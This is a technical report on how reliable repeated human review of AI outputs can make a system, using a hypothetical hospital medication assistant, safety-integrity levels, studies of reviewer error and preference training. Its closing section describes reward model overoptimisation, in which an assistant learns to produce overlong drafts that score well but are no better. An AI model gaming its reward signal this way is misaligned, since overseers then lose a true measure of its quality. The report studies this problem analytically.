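# Measuring the Reliability That Repeated Human Review of AI Outputs Can Achieve

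## What repeated human review is, and how reliable high-stakes systems must be

In repeated human review, people judge a sample of an AI system's outputs, developers change the system in response to improve it, and reviewers then judge the changed system's outputs. This cycle is the review loop, and one pass through it, ending in an updated system, is a round. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write a complete specification, since people can often recognise a bad output even when they cannot define one in advance. It is less clear whether the method can make a system reliable enough for a hospital ward or a power station, where one bad output may do grave harm.

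In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI assistant that reads a patient's record and a doctor's short instruction, then drafts a medication order with the drug, dose and schedule. It produces 2,000 drafts a day. In the first round of review, pharmacists draw 1,000 drafts at random from a week's output, compare each with the patient's record, and flag 76. Two of the flagged drafts schedule methotrexate daily. People with rheumatoid arthritis take it once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. The developers correct the flagged drafts, add the corrected versions to the training data and retrain the model.

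For the second round, the pharmacists draw another 1,000 drafts from the retrained assistant and flag 57. Every methotrexate order in the sample is now weekly, but three drafts schedule azathioprine weekly when patients take it daily, a fault nobody saw in the first round. The developers correct those too, and a third round begins. The fall from 76 flags to 57 may reflect a better assistant, easier cases that week, or pharmacists who had grown tired of checking.

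### Three uses of the same judgement

A pharmacist's verdict on a draft can serve three purposes, which are easy to confuse because the pharmacist does much the same thing for each.

One purpose of human review is to supply a training signal. Developers use the reviewers' verdicts to see what to correct, or feed them into a procedure such as preference training, which adjusts a model towards outputs that people favour. For this purpose, it is useful to review cases where failures are likely, such as orders for children or for patients with failing kidneys.

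To measure how often the assistant fails on the wards, however, the pharmacists must review drafts as they come. If they review only the suspicious ones, the failure rate they find has no fixed relation to the rate in ordinary use. They also can't use drafts that the developers have already trained the assistant on, because it may have learned those cases and little else.

The remaining purpose of review is approval. A pharmacist checks an order before it reaches the patient and stops it if it is wrong. This protects that patient without necessarily changing the assistant. Approval also affects what a measurement means, because the assistant's failure rate on the ward is different when a pharmacist reviews every draft than when it works alone.

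The other two purposes would matter less if people could carefully approve every output. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) assumes that they cannot. In its setting, people can judge any example during training, but the same check is too slow or too expensive to run on every output in use. Otherwise, the paper points out, one could simply filter the outputs. The hospital might manage a quick look at 2,000 drafts a day, but it could hardly give each one the hour that a difficult case deserves.

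### What a reliability claim contains

"The assistant is 96% accurate" describes average performance. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), turning it into a claim about reliability requires a definition of failure, a specified "operational envelope", and documented evidence.

A failure is an output or action that violates a stated definition of what the system must not do. The hospital might define a failure as a draft that, if a doctor signed it and a nurse followed it, would give the patient a drug on their allergy list, or a dose or schedule outside the hospital's safe limits. Pan and colleagues use a wider definition that includes unauthorised actions, privacy breaches, and correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. They count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and hands the case to a person.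 The wider definition covers more of what can go wrong, but it is harder to apply, because a pharmacist can check a dose against a chart in a minute, while two pharmacists may disagree for much longer about whether a page of machine-written reasoning was sound.

The envelope, or operating conditions, consists of the users, inputs, tools and environment for which the claim is supposed to hold. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why every claim needs one. A conventional program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault, so the uncertainty is in when such an input will next arrive. The failure rate, meaning the probability of failure per demand (each occasion on which someone uses the system), therefore depends on both the system and the inputs it receives. Littlewood gives the example of an operating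 system that is far more reliable at one site than at another. If the hospital moves its assistant from a general ward to a children's cancer ward, the failure rate may change even though nobody has changed the software.

Pan and colleagues argue that measured results support a claim only about the exact configuration that produced them. After changing a model, prompt, tool or workflow, developers must retest whatever the change affects. This complicates repeated review, because every round ends in a change. The first-round count of 76 flags, for example, applies to a version of the assistant that the hospital no longer uses.

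### When one failure is too many

For many uses, average performance matters most. A writing assistant that produces one clumsy paragraph in fifty is still a good one. Ziegler and colleagues contrast average-case performance with high-stakes reliability, which they define as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment. In their set-up, a score r(x, y) rates how good output y is for input x, and developers try to raise its average over typical inputs. A separate yes-or-no test c(x, y) marks catastrophes, which developers try to make as rare as possible, on unusual inputs as well as typical ones, without losing much of the average score. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score for AI agents, because an average would obscure the harm from an agent that behaves safely 99%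 of the time and catastrophically in the remaining 1%.

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano describes when it is enough to fix each failure after it happens. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and therefore care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers then don't have to foresee the difficult cases. The system handles some of them badly for a while, but it improves as developers retrain it on them, and the total harm stays small.

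In the formal version, T is the number of decisions, k is the number of decisions made before training on a mistake can take effect, and ρ is the most loss any one decision can cause. The goal is for total loss, compared with that of a well-behaved system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. Four times as many decisions then bring only about twice the loss, and the loss per decision shrinks towards zero. This is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

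The hospital example shows how that condition fails. If a round takes four weeks, the assistant produces 56,000 drafts before a correction reaches the wards. If the fault is an ugly abbreviation, ρ is tiny and the loop works as Christiano describes. But at the first round's rate of two in a thousand, about 112 drafts would put a patient on daily methotrexate before the retrained model arrived, and retraining does nothing for a patient who has already taken the drug. The same product can thus be low-stakes for one kind of failure and high-stakes for another.

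Christiano acknowledges gaps in the argument. The √T guarantee is a theorem for convex loss functions, which have no suboptimal local minima where training can get stuck. Neural networks' losses are not convex, and for them he offers only reasons to expect something similar. The derivation also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was, whereas a hospital has only its pharmacists' opinions. Low-stakes decisions can still cause harm. Christiano imagines things deteriorating "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which the people watching can understand.

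A good training signal is not enough to make a system reliable when the stakes are high. In the interview that Filan published as *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler says that a system could perform perfectly throughout training and still fail afterwards. Ziegler and colleagues describe two ways a failure can escape correction. The inputs in use may differ from those in training, or the failure may be too rare to turn up. For example, a fault that affects one draft in 100,000 has a 99% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, but at 2,000 drafts a day it occurs about every seven weeks.

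### Targets from established fields

Ziegler told Filan that the rate must be "very, very low". Older branches of engineering have had to specify numbers.

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a software-based protection system that shuts down the reactor when needed. According to Littlewood, the original requirement was a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, or one in ten thousand. The experts who reviewed the evidence agreed that it supported 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety case found that 10⁻³ was enough, partly because a much simpler hard-wired system backed up the software.

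Requirements for flight control are much stricter. Littlewood gives 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, or one per billion hours, and Rabanser and colleagues cite the same figure as the US aviation regulator's target for catastrophic errors. Some requirements are stated as downtime instead, such as one American air traffic control system's goal of no more than three seconds of expected downtime a year.

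The general scale comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the most demanding. The ranges below come from IEC (1997), the final draft of the first edition, and match the table for the current 2010 edition in Lundteigen (2026), *Functional Safety*. Each range includes its lower figure and excludes its upper one.

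| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure per demand (low-demand use) | Dangerous failures per hour (high-demand or continuous use) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Sizewell's eventual figure of 10⁻³ is at the strict end of level 2, and its original figure of 10⁻⁴ is at the strict end of level 3. Secondary accounts sometimes misstate the top level. Rabanser and colleagues give it as a probability below 10⁻⁵, but the standard allows no claim below 10⁻⁵ per demand, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, for a single system. IEC (1997) describes these figures as the limit of what relatively complex systems could achieve at the time. Lundteigen reports that some industries still rule out level 4 as unrealistic, while many railway signalling functions meet it.

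These are targets, and a system can carry a level without having shown the matching failure rate in a test. According to the notes in IEC (1997), engineers can calculate whether they have met the target only for hardware. For systematic faults, which come from design and include software errors, they must rely on qualitative techniques and judgement, partly because demonstrating such low rates by testing takes an enormous number of trials. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), again has a table for each mode of use and now clarifies its scope on artificial intelligence. It should be published in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

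### Rates per demand and rates per hour

The table's figures for reactor protection (10⁻³) and flight software (10⁻⁹) are in different units, so they don't show that flight software must be a million times more reliable. A protection system may sit idle for years, so its reliability is measured by how often it fails when it is needed. Flight control runs all the time. The IEC explanation in Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives fly-by-wire control as an example of continuous operation, where a dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless some other safeguard intervenes. No separate demand has to occur first, so engineers count failures per unit of time.

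Converting between the two units requires the demand rate. In Lundteigen's formula, the rate of hazardous events equals the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. Suppose a reactor protection system meets one demand a year. At 10⁻³ per demand, it fails once in a thousand years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. The medication assistant meets 2,000 demands a day, so at the same 10⁻³ it fails twice a day, or about 0.08 times an hour. To reach 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, the assistant would have to fail on only roughly one in 83 billion drafts.

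Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, work through the case of an industrial valve that must open to release gas to a flare. They hold the tolerable accident frequency fixed and vary only how often the valve has to act. At two demands a year, the safety function may fail on five in every thousand demands (level 2), but at twenty it may fail on only five in every ten thousand (level 3). The limit per hour is the same in both cases, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ when calculated from their figures, which is level 1. The level therefore also depends on whether the limit is expressed per demand or per hour.

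Reviewers judge outputs one at a time, so the natural unit for a review loop is a failure rate per demand. To estimate the harm from that rate, the hospital also needs to know how many drafts the assistant produces and how many of the bad ones someone stops.

### How good the reviewer is

The pharmacists have to stop the bad drafts, but they sometimes approve bad ones and reject good ones. Suppose a senior panel rechecks all 1,000 drafts from the first round, with full records and no time limit, and finds 40 real failures.

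| | Pharmacists flagged | Pharmacists passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real failures | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Acceptable drafts | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 76 | 924 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a reviewer flags, here 28 of 40, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that a reviewer wrongly flags, here 48 of 960, or 5%. Judging a reviewer requires both figures, since a pharmacist who flagged every draft would have 100% sensitivity but also a 100% false alarm rate. Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms when acceptable drafts far outnumber failures. Here, 48 of the 76 flags were on acceptable drafts.

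If the same pharmacists approved each order with the same skill, the 12 failures they missed would reach the ward. Their review would cut the failure rate from the assistant's 4% to 1.2%, which is still twelve times the figure that Sizewell B's protection software had to meet per demand. The hospital can calculate this only because the panel supplied the right answers, and most review loops have no such panel.

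Anyone who plans to rely on a review loop in a setting like this needs to answer three questions. Can repeated review and correction make a system reliable enough for uses where one failure does grave harm? Which measurements would show that the system is reliable enough? How far do reviewers' errors of judgement limit both the system's reliability and the ability to prove it?

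## What human reviewers catch and miss

The pharmacists' 70% sensitivity is an invented figure. A real reviewer's sensitivity depends on the task and can change over a single shift. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cautions that clinicians who check AI-generated content will not always be effective or consistent reviewers. Reviewers may disagree about what counts as a failure, lack the knowledge or time to recognise one, stop paying attention because failures are rare, or defer to AI output that sounds confident. These problems call for different remedies.

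### Disagreement about what counts as a failure

Without a senior panel, developers can have two people review the same outputs and count how often they agree, but this figure is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers never read the outputs, and each flags 5% of them at random. Both pass a given output with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and both flag it with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so they agree 90.5% of the time.

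Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each reviewer flags, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

The random reviewers have a kappa of zero. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a negative value means that reviewers agree less often than expected by chance. If two pharmacists read the same 1,000 drafts, each flags 50, and 30 of the flags coincide, they differ on 40 drafts and agree on 96%. Their kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58, although their raw agreement is only 5.5 percentage points above the random reviewers' 90.5%. Even a high kappa doesn't show that reviewers are right, since two pharmacists using the same faulty dosing chart would agree perfectly.

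For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It divides the variance in the ratings into a part due to real differences between the outputs (σ²ₒ), a part due to some reviewers being stricter than others (σ²ᵣ), and a remainder (σ²ₑ). The form for a single reviewer's ratings is

ICC = σ²ₒ / (σ²ₒ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₑ).

By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

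*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports the ICC for three certified psychiatrists who rated AI replies to messages about mental health problems. The researchers wrote the messages and collected 360 replies from four language models. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, the psychiatrists independently rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The ICC ranged from 0.087, for whether a reply made the AI's limits clear, to 0.295, for active listening. Pooled over all the factors, it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variance in the ratings reflected differences between the replies.

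Averaging several reviewers' ratings increases reliability because it divides the last two variance terms by the number of reviewers. For these three psychiatrists, averaging raised the pooled figure to 0.525. By the same formula, reaching 0.75 would take nine psychiatrists for the pooled ratings and 32 for the factor with the least agreement.

But it's unclear what such an average would mean, because the psychiatrists applied different standards. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for clarity about the AI's limits, and explained in an interview that they gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to avoid presenting itself as therapy and to suggest professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that this one gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues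 conclude that the average of such ratings doesn't represent anyone's clinical judgement.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more where mistakes could do the most harm. On the five-point scale, their ratings deviated from one another by an average of 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They disagreed about as much on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations as on those about suicide.

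Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent their profession, and since each rated every reply only once, nobody knows how consistent their own ratings would have been. The ICC can also be low because the outputs are much alike, which leaves few real differences for the ratings to reflect. But clinicians also disagree when no AI is involved. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis in which agreement between clinicians, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder.

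### Missing knowledge and missing time

Reviewers who agree on what a failure is may still be unable to detect one. A psychiatrist told Jafari and colleagues that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Another said the same reply could suit one patient and harm another, so each reviewer has to imagine the reader, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." More careful reading can't recover facts the transcript doesn't contain. The pharmacists have more information because they can compare a draft with the patient's record, but they too will pass a dangerous order if the patient mentioned an allergy to a nurse and nobody wrote it down.

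Reviewing every draft the hospital's assistant produces would take about four full-time pharmacists at one minute per draft, or 250 at an hour per draft.

Surveys of how often people check AI output reveal little about what they catch and miss. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered the question on checking said they did it at least some of the time. This figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how many mistakes they caught. The paper also cites a survey in which knowledge workers named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically about their work.

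A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment* lists four conditions for meaningful oversight of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge a recommendation, and the practical ability to intervene. The last condition matters because a pharmacist who spots a tenfold overdose can't protect the patient if the order has already gone to the ward.

### When failures become rare

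If a review loop works, failures become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, where a person looks for a target among distractors and reports whether it is there.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, ran a typical version. In each of 1,420 searches, participants looked at 16 coloured letters and reported whether there was a T among the Ls. The T appeared in half of the searches for one group and a tenth for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. It never told them whether their answers were right. Among the 60 people whose data the researchers kept, those searching for the rarer target missed it more often.

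Reviewers can miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of searches or fewer, and radiologists have missed as many as 30%. Targets are often much rarer in professional searches than in laboratory ones. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening.

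Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. Suppose each draft gives a pharmacist some impression of how wrong it looks. Failures look worse on average, but the impressions overlap, and the pharmacist flags any draft that looks worse than some threshold. Misses could rise because failures have become harder to tell from acceptable drafts, or because the pharmacist has raised the threshold. The standard measure of how well someone can tell them apart is

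d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. At 70% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, the pharmacists' d′ is about 2.17. If they demand stronger evidence before flagging, so that their false alarm rate falls to 1%, the same d′ gives a sensitivity of only 44%. They are as skilled as before, but they now miss more than half of the failures.

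In visual search, people seem to raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rarer, people required much more evidence before reporting one (standardised effect −1.80, 95% interval −2.14 to −1.46), but their ability to tell targets from distractors showed no reliable change. Expertise made no significant difference. The size of the shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. However, the shift grew as the gap between the rare and common conditions widened, and most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of searches. The shift could therefore be larger for the methotrexate error, which appeared in only 0.2% of the hospital's first sample.

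Dewis and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is mind wandering. Their participants missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the statistical comparisons, knowing how common the target was added little once the model included mind wandering. They do not attribute the whole effect to it, partly because the best models were only slightly better than the others. Mind wandering also led to more false alarms, which a higher threshold alone would not produce. Both explanations may be right, since Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found a smaller threshold shift without feedback.

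Either cause would make approval protect the hospital less. Suppose that after several rounds the assistant's real failures fall from 40 to 10 per thousand drafts, while the pharmacists' sensitivity falls from 70% to 44%. The assistant then fails a quarter as often, but the number of failures reaching the wards falls only by about half, from 12 to 5.6 per thousand drafts.

Reading a medication order differs from finding a T among Ls, and in some tasks the threshold moves the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that varied by degree, one at a time and without feedback. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include items they would have left out before. Reviewers who judge whether replies are rude or misleading might do the same, flagging milder cases as the blatant ones disappear. The assistant could then improve from round to round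 while the number of flags stayed the same.

### Deferring to the machine

Unlike someone doing an ordinary visual search, a reviewer of AI output usually has a suggested answer on the screen. The reviewer may accept the machine's answer even when their own judgement or the evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI system breaking down. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, half of them abnormal, and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendation. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five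 of the third ten and none of the last ten.

The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the two middle blocks, where the AI was right 60% and 50% of the time, they did better than the AI, so they overruled some of its mistakes, but they did worse than doctors judging without its advice. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the 42% of answers that were incorrect all matched the AI's recommendations.

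Few of the doctors noticed that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, six of the 48 (12.5%) said so without prompting. The number rose to 18 (37.5%) when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

One proposed safeguard is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Half of the doctors classified each recording alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise their answer. The researchers expected this group to resist the failing system better, but in the last block the group's accuracy was 52%, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The trial therefore gives no support to the idea that judging first helps. It doesn't show that judging first does harm either, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. A rough 95% interval for the gap, calculated from the reported figures,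 runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it.

In the group that judged alone, the accuracy of first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so these doctors were reaching about as many correct answers as before and then giving up some of them. Their confidence in those first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised 96% accuracy led doctors to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it.

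The trial was small and artificial. Of the 48 "physicians", 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents still working under supervision, although experience did not affect the results. They had no patient to examine and only a brief description of each case. The AI's reliability always fell in the same order, and far faster than it might in a hospital. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning. They therefore can't fully separate the effect of bad advice from that of mismatched displays. The mismatch alone seems an unlikely explanation, because the doctors who made a judgment before seeing the AI's advice had the same mismatched displays, and their initial accuracy held up.

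Reviewers can also overrule correct AI recommendations. In the first block, the AI's recommendations were 90% accurate, but the doctors using them were only 81% accurate. The doctors must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes other research in which physicians frequently dismissed accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

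This becomes a bigger problem as the system improves. Let p be the share of the machine's answers that are wrong, s the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of its right answers that they wrongly change. Review raises overall accuracy only if

s × p > f × (1 − p).

If the machine is wrong one time in ten, review reduces errors only when reviewers are more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. That ratio must exceed 999 if the machine is wrong one time in a thousand. The hospital could reasonably accept a lower ratio, because wrongly stopping an order usually leads to a delay and a phone call, while failing to catch an order for daily methotrexate may kill the patient. This holds only if flagged orders are checked again and the second check is correct.

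A confident machine might sway people because of what it recommends or because it is a machine. To separate these two effects, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, because some teachers saw work with four of five answers correct, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with only one correct, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a human colleague or an AI system and asked the teachers what mark they would give.

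When the mark teachers saw was too harsh, their own marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the distance from the fair mark was 22% larger under the AI label. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Teachers were thus more willing to let an unfairly low mark stand when they thought it came from an AI, with no evidence that they overcorrected the AI's marks.

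Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how able and responsible the teachers thought the AI was. This part of the study is less convincing, because they measured those opinions after the teachers had chosen a mark, and they also report that teachers considered the human grader more able than the AI in both situations. The teachers' poor performance under either label may be more troubling. Every answer in the exercise already carried a note saying whether it was correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark with simple arithmetic. Yet when a supposed colleague had given a harsh mark, the average remaining error was nearly half of the original three-point error.

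### Conditions under which reviewers do better

Reviewers are more likely to agree when they have clear criteria. A criterion such as "methotrexate more than once a week for rheumatoid arthritis" leaves a pharmacist little to interpret. Similarly, both of the psychiatrists who disagreed about the AI's limits could answer "Does the reply tell the user that it comes from an AI and not a professional?" from the text, but somebody would still have to decide whether a reply without the reminder counts as a failure. Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would settle such differences, and they recommend recording each reviewer's standard instead of averaging it away. To make a reliability claim, though, developers have to choose a definition of failure, and they should do so openly before review starts.

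Reviewers also need evidence they can check. A pharmacist with the patient's record and a dosing chart can establish that a dose is wrong, while a psychiatrist reading one reply has to guess what will happen to the person who received it. The Greek teachers showed that people don't always use the evidence they are given. Interfaces that direct attention to the right evidence might help, and a later section covers AI assistance designed to do this.

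The usual form of prompt feedback on errors can make reviewers' performance worse, even though it is meant to counter fading attention. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every search whether they were right was associated with a larger low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, which may teach people to expect no target.

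Feedback works better when reviewers also have more failures to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve the detection of rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked placed short bursts, in which targets were common and people received feedback, between longer stretches with rare targets and no feedback. Just adding a few known targets may not be enough. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

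The hospital could copy the successful version by starting each shift with a short batch of drafts, many with planted errors, and immediately showing the pharmacists which errors they missed. It should expect more false alarms afterwards, as in the original experiments. It would also have to prevent the planted errors from reaching patients and exclude them from its count of the assistant's failures.

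## How a round of feedback changes a model

Flagging a draft does not by itself change the assistant, so in the first two rounds the hospital's developers wrote a corrected version of each flagged draft and trained the model to imitate it, a method called supervised fine-tuning. This works only if someone can write the right answer. Preference training is easier for reviewers, who only have to say which of two outputs is better.

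### One round of preference training

The developers take a prompt x, such as a patient's record and a doctor's instruction. They have the current model produce two drafts, y and y′, and ask a pharmacist which is better. They repeat this for thousands of prompts.

Training produces far more drafts than pharmacists could read, so the developers next fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the pharmacists' choices to predict which outputs people will approve. It gives each draft a score, r(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

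P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

Two drafts with equal scores each win half the time, and a draft that scores 2 points higher wins 88% of the time. The developers adjust the reward model to make the pharmacists' choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters, so a score has no natural zero. If both drafts schedule methotrexate daily, the pharmacist still has to choose one, and the comparison provides no information about the fault they share.

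The developers then train the assistant to produce drafts that score well, with a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. If π₀ is the starting model and π the updated one, they look for the π that maximises

average r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the updated model's own outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. λ sets how heavily the developers penalise drift. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the ideal solution. It multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At λ = 1, if one draft scores 2 points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 7.4.

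The two formulas show how much reviewers' mistakes matter. Suppose an instruction has only two possible drafts, a correct one with weekly methotrexate and a wrong one with daily methotrexate, and the model writes the daily one twice in a thousand times. If pharmacists pick the wrong draft in 5% of comparisons, a perfectly fitted reward model scores the correct draft about 2.9 points higher. At λ = 1, training then divides the odds of the daily draft by 19, to about one in 9,500. At λ = 0.5, it divides them by 361, to about one in 180,000. Occasional mistakes slow the improvement but don't reverse it. If pharmacists instead prefer the daily draft 60% of the time, perhaps because it comes with a more convincing explanation, training multiplies its odds by 1.5 at λ = 1 and by 2.25 at λ = 0.5.

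The next round starts with new pairs of drafts from the updated model and new choices from the pharmacists. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was already working this way in 2022, periodically collecting new human feedback and training a new reward model on it.

Practice had changed by 2025 and 2026. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Models increasingly work as agents that write code and use tools, and developers can reward them for passing automatic tests instead of asking a person to compare outputs. Anthropic also trains its models on written explanations of how they should behave.

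### Why old comparisons go out of date

A reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those it learned from. Suppose that in the first round the better drafts tend to be longer because they mention the patient's kidney function. The reward model may learn that longer is better, and the assistant then learns to write notes longer than any in the comparisons. The extra words no longer help, but the score keeps rising. In the next round, the pharmacists compare some of these overlong drafts and can mark them down.

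Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a language model against each of the smaller reward models. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. This is overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

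Gao and colleagues describe the gain in gold score, R, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model towards outputs that score well, they found

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

For best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model alone and picks the highest-scoring of n outputs, they found

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. By calculus, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

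Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. The drift penalty had only about the same effect on gold score as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

They also used the reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit of fresh rounds. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, then

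R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra gain is βd log k. The peak also moves to k times its original distance, so developers can change the model more before its quality starts to fall. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption over several rounds, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very small.

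Later research supports the general pattern but not necessarily the exact curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The measure of quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the data don't show which formula is correct.

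Aouad and colleagues revise the picture by asking how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality among possible outputs, and p is the share of those outputs relevant to a given prompt. For a small K, the drift limit holds the gain back. Once K is larger than the logarithm, allowing more drift can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to support it. The permitted drift should therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

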